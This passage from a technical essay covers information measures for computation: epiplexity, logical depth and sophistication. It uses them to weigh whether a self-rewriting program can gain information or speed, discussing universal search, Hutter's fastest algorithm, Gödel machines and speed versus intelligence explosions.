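The last two entries for the generator come from a theorem by Finzi and colleagues about observers limited to polynomial time. Let n be the number of bits in the output, and let ε be the largest amount by which a fast test's probability of accepting the generator's output can exceed its probability of accepting a truly random string. They prove that the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε and that the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant. If ε were 2^(−40), nε would be about a millionth of a bit.

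The proof turns any fast model P into a test. A string passes if P gives it a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)), which means that P saves at least t bits on it. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, so a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^(−t). The generator's output can pass with probability at most ε higher, or the test would distinguish it from a random string. Summing over t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average. Every fast model therefore needs nearly n bits on average for the data. A model that treats all strings as equally likely needs only n bits plus a constant for the program and data together. The best model's total can't be larger, so its program must be short.

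The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which is true if and only if one-way functions exist. The generators must resist even tests that contain extra information prepared for each input length, because P can contain up to about n bits of such information. The theorem also describes only what happens as seeds get longer, so for a seed of exactly 256 bits we have to assume a particular ε and a time limit far too short to try all 2^256 seeds.

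A fast deterministic function can therefore raise time-bounded entropy by at least n − k − nε − c bits. Here the increase is about 999,744 bits minus a constant, even though the function adds almost no Kolmogorov complexity or Shannon entropy. But all of the increase is noise, so a program that printed these bits and trained on them would learn nothing.

If a reversible function and its inverse are both short and fast, applying the function to data raises the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by at most the length of the two programs plus a constant. This is because a model can undo the function before calculating a probability and apply it after drawing a sample. Finzi and colleagues recommend that anyone making synthetic data use functions without simple, fast inverses.

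### Structure in the form of a secret key

The theorem on generators leaves open whether any data has high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that some does, again assuming secure one-way functions exist. They show there is a sequence of random variables X_n, each over n-bit strings, whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n.

The paper's example uses a pseudorandom function with an m-bit key, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. X_n consists of a random m-bit input followed by the function's output, which is a little over 4m bits long. A model that stores the key can calculate the output from the input, so it needs about m bits for its program and m bits for the data. A model that treats everything as random needs more than 5m bits for the data. There are only about 2m programs of up to log m bits, and each can do well for only a negligible share of keys,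 because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the function's outputs from random bits. There is therefore at least one key for which none of these programs does well, and the best model for that key must be longer than log m bits.

This guarantee is weak, since log m is only about 20 for a key of a million bits. The growth is logarithmic because the assumption only requires fast tests to have an advantage smaller than 1 over any polynomial in m. If the advantage were exponentially small, the same counting argument would give growth proportional to m.

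A more serious problem is that the program generating the data must already contain the key, so the example doesn't show that a program can produce more structure than it started with. A time-limited learner can't acquire this structure from examples either, because working out the key, or learning to predict the outputs without it, would mean breaking the function. Epiplexity can therefore include structure that a time-limited observer could use if someone supplied it, but couldn't discover. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes a related point, calling epiplexity a static quantity that doesn't describe how learning happens.

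### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, which here is the average number of bits the network needs to encode each token, a small unit of data such as a character. Counting the bits needed to store the parameters would greatly overstate what a network has learned, because 160 million parameters at 16 bits each take up 2.56 billion bits even before training starts.

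Their simpler estimate uses prequential coding. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data with the network, both train on that piece, and they repeat this with the next. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network. To separate the two, the method subtracts the number of bits that the data would have taken with the final network:

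|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)),

where Z_i is the ith piece of data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area under the curve and above the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits a token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is half of 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. It is near zero for random data, on which the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, on which the loss falls almost at once.

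*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures a network's description length by the same area, so a network is simple if it learns from few examples.

Finzi and colleagues accept that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity from another, and the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. The step also relies on symmetry of information, which probably fails when time is limited, so a program of the estimated length might exist but run too slowly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved that the area does bound one kind of description length for trained parameters. That length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce, and differs from the length of a program with a fixed running time.

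The more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a teacher network on real data and a student network on data that the teacher generates. The sender can transmit any typical sample from the teacher instead of a particular one. Each sample takes about as many bits to transmit as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a measure of how far their predictions differ, plus a small overhead. The total number of bits is the length of an explicit program, with a known running time, that rebuilds the student by repeating its training.

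*Requential Coding* (2026), which presents the method in full, notes that the program describes the student but not the teacher. The sender's work grows exponentially with the divergence, so the method is mainly useful for measuring a network's size. The method also counts information that the student learns and later forgets.

In comparisons by Finzi and colleagues, the area estimate was usually several times larger than the teacher–student estimate, but the two mostly ranked datasets similarly. The teacher–student estimate takes two to ten times as long to compute. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute to obtain for each batch of data, so a network can't easily be trained to raise epiplexity directly.

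Even the rigorous method gives an upper bound only on the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. A better program that isn't a neural network might split that sum very differently between the two.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbors. They chose three of the 256 possible rules and ran rows of 64 cells for 48 steps under each. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the final row from the first, and measured the information in 100 million tokens of output.

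Rule 15 produces periodic patterns that are easy to reverse. The networks soon predicted them perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. On rule 30, which looks chaotic, the networks made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was almost zero. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, so epiplexity was high and entropy was moderate. Rule 54's patterns include gliders, small shapes that move along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can learn these without following every cell. The three programs differ by a few bits and run for the same number of steps, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much structure it produces.

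These figures describe transformers, but epiplexity is defined over all programs. Directly simulating any of the three rules takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row, far less computation than even the smallest network in the experiment uses, and the program is very short. By the definition, all three rules should therefore have almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy at these time limits. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one type of network as a source of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but here the error accounts for most of the result. They also mention that epiplexity could be defined for a limited class of models, which would better describe what they measured.

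In another experiment, they ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared two types of network. One predicted the final row directly, while the other first wrote out 15 intermediate rows, four steps apart. At small computing budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity at first rose with more computing, probably because they learned more kinds of glider and collision. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself, which has a short description. Finzi and colleagues regard this drop as unusual and expect epiplexity to rise with computing power for most natural data.

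### Hidden bits and reversed chess games

A model may also need skills that the program generating its data never used. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, where the author can pick the murderer first but the reader has to work out who it was. In their experiment, they ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells but hid the first few cells of the starting row from the network. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the least possible. The compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network learned to check all 2^h possible starting rows against the output. Epiplexity also rose with h, although hiding cells adds almost nothing to the program that generates the data.

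They found something similar with random sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol's probability depends on the one before. When the network received only some of these probabilities, it had to use those and estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequence only draws symbols and does no estimation. Epiplexity was higher in this case than when the network received all of the probabilities or none.

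In both cases the networks learned a method that isn't in the generator, but a person could write either method as a short program. With five hidden cells there are only 32 starting rows to try, and running each one for four steps of 32 cells takes 4,096 cell updates. The experiments are good evidence that networks can learn more than the rules that generated their data, but weaker evidence that the data had high epiplexity by the formal definition.

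The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on records of online chess games, written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. It is easy to work out the position from the moves, but much harder to recover the moves from the position. Shannon entropy is the same in both orders. Putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity at larger computing budgets, but the difference disappeared when little computing was available.

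They then trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks. The networks were about equally good at chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This fits the idea that the harder order forces a network to learn more about the board, though a difference on one task out of two is weak evidence.

Among other kinds of data, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, followed by chess games and then images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. They also derive a formula for epiplexity from published results on how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computing, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, or roughly 3% of the total information. Epiplexity in this formula grows as the number of tokens to the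 power 0.715, much faster than the logarithm in their theorem. But the formula relies on the less rigorous area estimate and assumes that the published trends continue.

### Whether epiplexity has a ceiling

Let G be a program that turns random bits into data in T_1 steps. An information ceiling for epiplexity would be a bound of the form

S_T2(G(U)) ≤ |G| + c_1,

for every time limit T_2 more than a constant above T_1, where U stands for the random bits. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that no such bound holds. Predicting G's output may require working backwards to the random bits, and there is probably no single fast method of doing this that works for every G. A model might then need a long list of special methods. This is a conjecture, and the experiments with transformers can't settle it.

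The bound holds for an observer with enough time. If G reads k random bits, an observer with about 2^k times as much time as G can run it on all 2^k inputs and count how often each output appears. This gives the exact probabilities from a program of |G| + c bits, and a longer program cannot have a smaller total. Since the count needs little memory, polynomially more time would be enough if P equaled PSPACE. A proof that the bound fails even for observers with polynomially more time would therefore settle a long-standing open problem by showing that P and PSPACE differ.

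For a closed program, k is zero and one run is enough. A model can run G and assign its output a probability of 1, so the epiplexity of that output is at most |G| + c for any observer with slightly more time than G took. As with K^t, only an observer who lacks the time to repeat the run can find more in the result than the program contained. This is the usual situation in practice, since a system may train for months and then have to answer within seconds.

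*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in market data. A risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of financial crises, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices can collapse. A self-rewriting program always has its own code, so whether it can learn from its own output depends on whether it has time to run that code again.

The definition also works badly for a single fixed string, which is all that a closed program produces. Suppose the time limit is 2^20 steps and the string is the 1,000-bit x from earlier sections, whose 100-bit program runs for 2^40 steps. A model that assigns every string the same probability has a very short program and needs 1,000 bits for the data. A model that contains a copy of x has a program of about 1,000 bits and needs none for the data. The totals are nearly equal, so a few bits of overhead determine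 whether the epiplexity of x is close to zero or close to 1,000, and switching to another programming language could reverse the answer. Bennett dealt with a similar instability in logical depth by adding the significance level, but epiplexity has no such allowance. The pseudorandom generator avoids the problem because its seed is random, and a model can't contain a copy of an output that hasn't been drawn yet.

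### An earlier measure of usable information

Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of information for limited observers in 2020. Their V-entropy is the lowest expected loss that any predictor from a chosen family can achieve, and usable information is how much that loss falls when the predictor receives extra data. According to Finzi and colleagues, this measure can also violate the data processing inequality, because processing, such as decrypting a message, can make data easier for a limited predictor to use.

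Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the time a predictor takes to run but not the time needed to find it. Their own estimates include training time in the limit. Their formal definition doesn't fully avoid the problem, though, because the best program may contain a secret key that no fast learner could find.

A more basic difference is that V-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable. Suppose a million-bit string alternates between 0 and 1 and is equally likely to start with either. Knowing the pattern saves almost a million bits, but the pattern takes only a few bits to describe, so the string's epiplexity is close to zero. Epiplexity measures the size of what there is to learn, which is a poor guide to how much an observer gains from learning it.

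### Later tests on training data

Finzi and colleagues suggest using epiplexity to choose training data. They cite an existing method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which favors the parts of a text collection on which the loss is falling fastest. ADO turned out to select data with higher epiplexity, and networks trained with it did better on a set of tasks than networks trained on the standard mixture. This evidence looks weaker because *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that simply training on the largest part of the same collection beat the leading selection methods.

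The same work tested a method that selects directly for high epiplexity. After 15 billion tokens of training, average accuracy on ten language tasks was 39.5% for networks with 124 million parameters and 43.3% for networks with 1.3 billion. The method matched ADO at the smaller size and beat it at the larger.

Data that a computer generates from scratch is closer to the case of a closed program. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained networks on automata whose update rules are themselves small neural networks, then on ordinary text. Starting with the automata gave better results than starting with web text or a curated collection of educational pages. The second stage still used human writing, so the result shows that generated data can prepare a network for text, but not that it can replace text.

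*PRECOCIAL* (2026) searched for programs whose output makes good training data and measured the output's epiplexity with the area estimate. Networks trained on output with higher epiplexity generally predicted text better later, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and a standard measure of prediction error. The final loss on the generated data, which reflects its randomness, had almost no relation to later performance. But epiplexity was much less reliable for choosing between programs from the same search. In two of three searches, the program kept after the fifth round had higher epiplexity than the final program, but the final program led to better predictions.

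## Whether a faster program counts as a better one

The information ceiling ignores running time, so a program that rewrote itself to print in a second what used to take it a million years would not count as having improved. Critics of the ceiling object that users have to wait for a program's results.

### AlphaZero after one game and after 10^20

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* used AlphaZero to argue that a faster program can be better. The source code for AlphaZero after one game of self-play and after 10^20 games differs by only about four characters, which specify the number of games, so the two programs have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. But the commenter would much rather have the version trained on more games, because "I want to play Go right now."

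AlphaZero makes random choices as it trains, but a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed could supply them, so a closed program could contain the whole run. A run of 10^20 games is unrealistic. At a million games a second, the owner of the one-game version would have to wait about three million years for the 10^20-game version.

Another commenter in the same discussion summarized the ceiling argument as the claim that a machine can build only machines it could simulate, so building them is pointless. The commenter thought this was more or less right given unlimited time, but that the new machine can run much faster than the simulation.

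The commenter who brought up AlphaZero also listed what an AI leaves unused. It may know the axioms of mathematics without having derived every theorem. It could download far more data than it has examined. In 2023, the commenter believed that no AI had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube. An AI could also carry out many more plans than it does, such as doing every remote job at once. It could improve by using more of any of these, or by running the same code faster or in a million copies. A closed program has less to draw on, because the videos, the jobs and the extra computers are outside it. It can still draw new inferences from what it already knows, and it may be able to run faster on its own hardware.

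The same commenter grants that the ceiling argument is partly right, since building a more intelligent successor won't tell you how an unseen coin landed, but adds that people who expect recursive self-improvement aren't overlooking this. This limit also doesn't apply to Go, where the rules alone determine which moves are best.

### Levin's universal search

A defender of the ceiling can answer that speed has limits too. On fixed hardware, no rewrite can make a task take less than one step. A generation that lasts a day at a billion steps a second takes about 2^46 steps, so its running time can halve at most 46 times.

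The defender can also argue that a very short program is already almost as fast as any program can be. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method, now called universal search, for any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length, so each extra bit of length halves a program's running time. It checks whatever the programs print and stops at the first correct answer. If there is none, it moves on to phase i + 1, where each of these programs gets twice as many steps. The programs are self-delimiting, which keeps the sum of 2^(−l) over all of them at or below 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps.

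Suppose a 100-bit program can solve a problem in 2^20 steps, or about a millisecond, including the time to check the answer. It first gets 2^20 steps in phase 120, so universal search may need around 2^120 steps. That is slower by a factor of about 2^100, or 10^30. The millisecond becomes 4 × 10^19 years, about three billion times the age of the universe. (The search may end sooner if another program gets there first. Levin's Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time it takes.)

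The factor of 2^100 depends on the length of the solver, not the size of the problem. If somebody discovers a faster way to factor numbers next year, universal search already matches its speed up to a constant factor. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends the argument to universal solvers. Any other universal solver is one of the programs the search tries, so none can be faster by more than a constant factor.

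For a self-rewriting program, that constant could be fairly small. Let P_0 contain universal search, and let the programs it tries read P_0's own code. One of them carries out n rounds of rewriting and then runs the resulting program on the problem. For n = 1,000, its length is about 17 bits plus a constant c. On problems that take the thousandth descendant longer than the rewriting took, P_0 is therefore slower by a factor of only about 2^17, or 131,000, times 2^c and a small number. So the log n term that limits a descendant's information also limits its speed advantage over P_0.

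But P_0 has to repeat the rewriting for every new problem. If each of the thousand generations ran for a day, the search could take 131,000 times a thousand days, or about 360,000 years, even if c were zero, while the descendant might answer in a second. As with the bound on depth, the time the generations took matters far more than their number.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, and it multiplies the solver's whole running time by an enormous factor. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a method that avoids both drawbacks when the problem has a formal specification. It starts from any program that computes the right function, however slowly, and runs three processes side by side:

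- With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all the proofs in a formal system. It keeps a program p whenever it finds a proof that p computes the same function as the original within a time bound t_p.
- With another 10%, it calculates these bounds for the input x that it has to deal with, and notes which program has the lowest.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs the best program found so far for 1 step, then starts again for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better one turns up, until a program finishes.

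As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, the main idea is to search through proofs instead of programs, which is possible because an algorithm can list every proof in a formal system. Hutter proves that the total time on input x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c

for every program p with such a proof. The constants c and d depend on p but not on x. Since most time bounds are easy to calculate, for large enough inputs the method takes about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed anyone could prove.

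Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The ordinary method takes about 2n^3 steps. Volker Strassen published a better one in 1969 that takes a constant times n^2.81 steps. Nobody knew whether a program could multiply them in a constant times n^2 log n steps. If such a program exists, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long on large matrices, even though nobody has found the program.

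The algorithm is also short, needing only a fixed number of bits more than the shortest program that provably computes the function, so Hutter concludes that the fastest program is also among the shortest. A longer program saves at most a finite number of steps. This helps the defender of the ceiling, because a closed program can contain a nearly optimal method from the start and then has only constants left to improve. It also undercuts the premise that a better program has to be more complex, at least where better means faster.

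### What the constants hide

Hutter's constant c is the number of steps needed to find the proof by brute force, and it grows faster than 2^L, where L is the length of the shortest proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof would fill less than two lines of text, which is very short for a formal proof that a program is correct and fast, yet c would be more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous" and regards the paper as a warning about the usual notation for running times, in which 10^42 is the same as 1.

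He gives an example of how much this notation can leave out. Li and Vitányi had proposed a simpler version of universal search, which numbers all programs and runs them in the order 1213121412131215. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets half the remaining steps, and so on. If program 1,000 is the solver, the slowdown is 2^1000, compared with roughly a million times a constant for Levin's version. But the simple version is slower than Levin's only by a constant factor, because Levin's search is one of the numbered programs it runs.

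By the same standard, which ignores constant factors, AlphaZero's training achieves nothing. A Go board has finitely many positions, so exhaustive search finds the perfect move in a fixed number of steps, and all programs that play perfectly are equally fast up to a constant. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) guesses that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. A search that would outlast the universe is useless for actual play, even though it is finite.

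Small changes to a program's store of methods can reduce these constants enormously. Suppose 70 bits of the 100-bit solver are a routine that the search has used before and can now call by a 10-bit name. The solver shrinks to 40 bits, the slowdown drops from 2^100 to 2^40, and the search takes about 37 years instead of 4 × 10^19. Shortening the solver by another ten bits would cut the search to about two weeks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver on this principle. It solves a series of tasks and reuses its earlier solutions. After training on simpler tasks, it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, for any number of disks. If Hutter's algorithm stores the proofs it has found, it likewise incurs the constant c only once.

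Achille and Soatto base a theory of learning on this. Where a checker exists, a solver can find a correct answer without training data by trying every possible answer, but learning from data can make it faster. They prove that the largest speed-up a dataset can provide is a factor of 2^I, where I is the number of bits of algorithmic information that the dataset shares with the solution.

For a closed program, which has to produce its own data, the theorem implies that the information ceiling also limits speed-up. The shared information can't exceed the complexity of the data, which is at most K(P_0) plus about log n. But if P_0 has a complexity of one megabyte, this limit allows a speed-up of 2^8,000,000, far more than any task on a physical computer could use. The theorem also doesn't count the time needed to extract the information.

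### Problems without a fastest program

The defender assumes that there is a best program to approach. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for some problems there isn't. His speedup theorem shows that for any computable degree of speedup, such as from t steps to log t, there is a function for which every program has a rival that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. This applies to the rival too, so the sequence of faster programs never ends.

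Blum's theorem allows endless speed-ups for some functions, but a closed program can't make full use of them to improve itself. Hutter notes that the ever faster programs get longer and that their sequence is incomputable, so no single program could print them all in order. Hutter's algorithm doesn't contradict the theorem because it considers only programs with a proof of correctness and a provable time bound. The functions in Blum's proof are also artificial, constructed to rule out every fast program in turn, so the theorem gives no reason to expect unlimited speed-ups for ordinary problems.

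Even a finite constant slowdown may leave a lot of speed to gain. The search routine in Levin's and Hutter's methods never changes, so its slowness is permanent. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* puts the typical slowdown at far more than 10^1000. It describes a program designed to reduce this slowdown, which can rewrite every part of itself, including the routine that looks for improvements.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal, which may take computing time into account. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone, and the machine makes the rewrite once it has that proof. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the machine won't make a rewrite that provably reduces its chances of finding a better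 one.

A Gödel machine could remove some waste that Hutter's algorithm can't. For instance, Hutter's algorithm requires programs to be correct for every input, even when the user cares about only one. A Gödel machine has to prove only what matters for its goal. If the machine removed a slowdown of 10^1000 in a single rewrite, its K would barely change.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass up any change it can't prove is an improvement. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof from its axioms, and others have proofs that need more time or memory than it has. The machine also has to find its first useful proof with the original searcher, a form of universal search with the same huge constants. The design guarantees that every rewrite is an improvement according to the machine's own axioms, but not that the first one will come within the hardware's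 lifetime.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In his 2012 article, Hutter asks what would follow if speed did grow without limit. He quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and human-level AIs take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this in the strict sense. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time to go once around the feedback loop rapidly shrinks towards zero, as it does in Yudkowsky's argument.

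Hutter calls rapid growth in computing resources a speed explosion, and rapid growth in intelligence far beyond the human level an intelligence explosion. He argues that a speed explosion can happen without an intelligence explosion. If a simulated world and everyone in it run a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the inhabitants speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, so their decisions should improve, but they get less information for every hour of thought. If only their surroundings speed up, they get more information and have less time to consider it.

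Many programs already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so extra speed can't make them play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer can work it out in full, so programs can keep getting closer to it. Hutter thinks the same may be true of intelligence in general. He and Legg had defined intelligence as average success across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. By this measure, the most intelligent agent is one they call AIXI, which no program can compute but programs could approach indefinitely. Hutter thinks people are probably far from this limit, but he leaves the question open.

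He also asks whether the faster of two programs with the same inputs and outputs is more intelligent, but doesn't settle the question. A deadline makes it much easier to answer, because the outputs are no longer the same if only one program has answered when time runs out. A program that plays Go against a clock makes better moves if it runs faster.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, tried to distinguish a faster program from a better one and admitted that it was hard. A faster computer can't do anything that a slower one couldn't do eventually. But Hall calculated that an AI with human abilities and a thousand times human speed could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He found it difficult not to call such a mind more powerful than a human one. He also thought that speed might not be enough, since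 people like Newton and Einstein are supposed to have seen things that others wouldn't have seen however long they took. He suggested that an AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while an equally fast one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself.

### What each side has to concede

When someone is waiting for the answer, defenders of the ceiling cannot conclude that a program has not improved just because it has gained no new information. They can still defend a limit on what a program and its descendants could ever compute. Lu (2026) proves a limit of this kind in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. However an agent revises its solvers, its tests and its methods of revision, the resulting programs can decide only questions that its original resources could settle in principle. The theorem does not bound running time, and Lu says explicitly that it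 sets no limit on the rate of self-improvement.

Besides the coin toss, critics have to concede that speed is worthless in a game a program already plays perfectly, and that on fixed hardware the gains must eventually run out. Hutter goes further and calls an intelligence explosion implausible in a virtual world with fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms, although he gives no argument for this. Finding a speed-up also takes time. AlphaZero has to be trained before anyone can use the trained version, and the wait is worthwhile only if the result then saves time on many games, or on one that can't be delayed. If a closed program spends a thousand days rewriting itself to save one day on a single problem, it finishes 999 days later than it would have without the rewrite.

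## Whether what computation adds is useful

Getting an answer faster is useful only if someone wants the answer. Logical depth measures the number of steps needed to produce a string, not how useful the string is, so a program could grow deeper for years without getting better at anything.

### Deep strings nobody needs

Logical depth does not measure usefulness. If a pseudorandom function has no shortcut, applying it a million times produces a string about as deep as an ephemeris that took equally long to calculate. Navigators would pay for the ephemeris, but nobody would have a use for the string.

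If a string follows entirely from what a buyer already knows, its depth suggests a maximum price. The buyer could compute the string instead, so they wouldn't pay more than the computation would cost them, including the cost of waiting. Most deep strings are worth far less than this maximum because nobody wants them.

The maximum doesn't apply to facts that a buyer can't compute. A password of 12 random keyboard characters contains about 79 bits, and it is shallow because a program that quotes it prints it at once, but it may still open a bank account. Similarly, about 49 bits are enough to pick out one square meter of the Earth's surface, and the right 49 bits could save a lost hiker. The password is valuable because it opens a particular account. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this value either, since it is about the same for almost every other string of 12 random characters.

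*Measuring Complexity* concludes that depth sometimes accompanies value but measures the work needed to produce something, and compares confusing the two to Marx's labor theory of value. It argues that, other things being equal, a simpler tool is more valuable because it is cheaper to design, make or use. It accepts that fitting a structure closely to its purpose takes computation, through evolution, learning or design. This would explain why so many valuable things are deep, even though depth doesn't make them valuable.

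Bennett's definition of logical depth excludes usefulness because he wanted a quantity that no quick process can raise by much, and usefulness can change in an instant. A password becomes worthless when its owner replaces it, and a neglected table of numbers becomes valuable when somebody finds a use for it, though neither string has changed. Depth can depend on what a receiver already has but not on what they want, so a chess endgame table is just as deep for someone with no interest in chess.

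### Sophistication

Sophistication is the length of the shortest description of the regular part of a string, with its random part left out. It seems closer to usefulness than depth is, because it measures the structure in the result instead of the time spent on it. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, trace the idea to Kolmogorov and to Moshe Koppel, who gave it its name. They define the sophistication of x at significance level c as

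soph_c(x) = the length of the shortest program p that halts on every input and prints x when given some input d, with |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c.

Here p is the regular part and d is the random part. Together they may be at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x. (K here does not require self-delimiting programs, which matters only for comparisons that must be exact to within a constant.) For a record of fair coin tosses, p can print its input, so the sophistication is a constant. A row of zeros also has almost no sophistication, because its whole description is short.

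The program p must halt on every input. Otherwise, p could be a universal machine and d the shortest program for x, and every string would have the same small sophistication. But p can still be a universal machine with a time limit, since that always halts. The 1,000-bit string from the earlier sections has a 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps. For this string, p can run any input for up to 2^40 steps and print the result, or print a zero if the input hasn't finished. This p needs only a fixed routine plus a few bits to specify the time limit. If c is large enough to cover those extra bits, the string has almost no sophistication, despite its depth.

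### When a string has one without the other

In that example, the sophistication came from the bits needed to specify a time limit, which suggests how the two measures are related. Antunes and colleagues convert depth from steps into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before it halts. This is the inverse of the busy beaver function. On this scale, 2^40 steps convert to very few bits, because a short program can count that high. They prove that for a string of n bits, converted depth and sophistication differ by at most a term of order log n, provided the significance level may also shift by that much.

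One half of the proof starts from a program p and an input d that together give x. Because p always halts, it has a maximum running time on inputs of the same length as d. A program only slightly longer than p can calculate this time from p and the length of d, and then run for at least that long. The converted depth of x is therefore at most the length of p plus a logarithmic term.

For the other half, suppose a k-bit program prints x in no more time than the slowest halting l-bit program takes. We list the outputs of all k-bit programs in the order they finish and insert a marker each time an l-bit program halts. There are at most 2^l markers, so about l bits specify the segment that contains x. That segment serves as the regular part, and the position of x within it as the random part. Long segments are rare, so they take fewer bits to specify, and the total stays close to k bits.

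The two measures can still differ widely if the significance level may shift only by a constant. Antunes and colleagues construct strings of unlimited length whose converted depth is close to the maximum while their sophistication stays below a fixed bound. These strings are almost random, and the effect comes from how the definition counts bits. There are 2^k strings of k bits but (k + 1)2^k ways to divide such a string into p and d, so the position of the division can carry up to about log k uncounted bits, or about 20 when k is a million. Self-delimiting programs remove this effect. Even then, for any fixed significance level, infinitely many strings have a sophistication that exceeds their converted depth at level zero by at least some fixed fraction of their length.

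Sophistication is also unstable. For infinitely many strings, raising the significance level from c to c plus a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three-quarters of the string's length. A sophistication value, like a depth value, therefore means little without its significance level.

### Why nobody can exhibit a highly sophisticated string

Highly sophisticated strings exist, but no short program can print one. Any program that prints x can serve as the regular part of x if it ignores its input, so the sophistication of x can't exceed K(x) by more than a constant. It is also impossible to prove that a particular string x is highly sophisticated, because the proof would also show that K(x) is large, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that above a fairly low bound.

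Coin tosses easily produce strings with a high K(x), but almost never highly sophisticated ones. Kolmogorov called strings of nearly maximal sophistication "absolutely non-stochastic". These strings contain a great deal of information about the halting problem, and Antunes and colleagues report a general belief that they can't appear with high probability in a statistical experiment. A stricter definition, which also requires a short, always-halting program to recover the regular part from x, gives large values more often, and under it some experiments produce highly sophisticated strings with non-negligible probability.

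The halting problem also makes sophistication a poor guide to usefulness. Let N be the number of halting programs whose length is K(x). The first digits of N are enough to work out a nearly shortest regular part for x, whatever x is about. A genome and a novel with the same complexity and the same high sophistication could therefore have regular parts that come from the same digits of N, and a reader would learn nothing about biology or the plot from those digits.

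Sophistication also can't measure what a self-rewriting program achieves. By the slow growth law, a closed program that starts shallow and runs for 10^17 steps can reach a depth of at most about 10^17, at a slightly higher significance level. Since a program of a few hundred bits can run that long, the last generation's sophistication is at most a few hundred bits plus a logarithmic term. This bound holds whether the run produced a strong Go player or only hashed zeros. Epiplexity avoids this by limiting the time available to the regular part, but it doesn't measure usefulness either.

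### A proposal to make a superintelligence maximize depth

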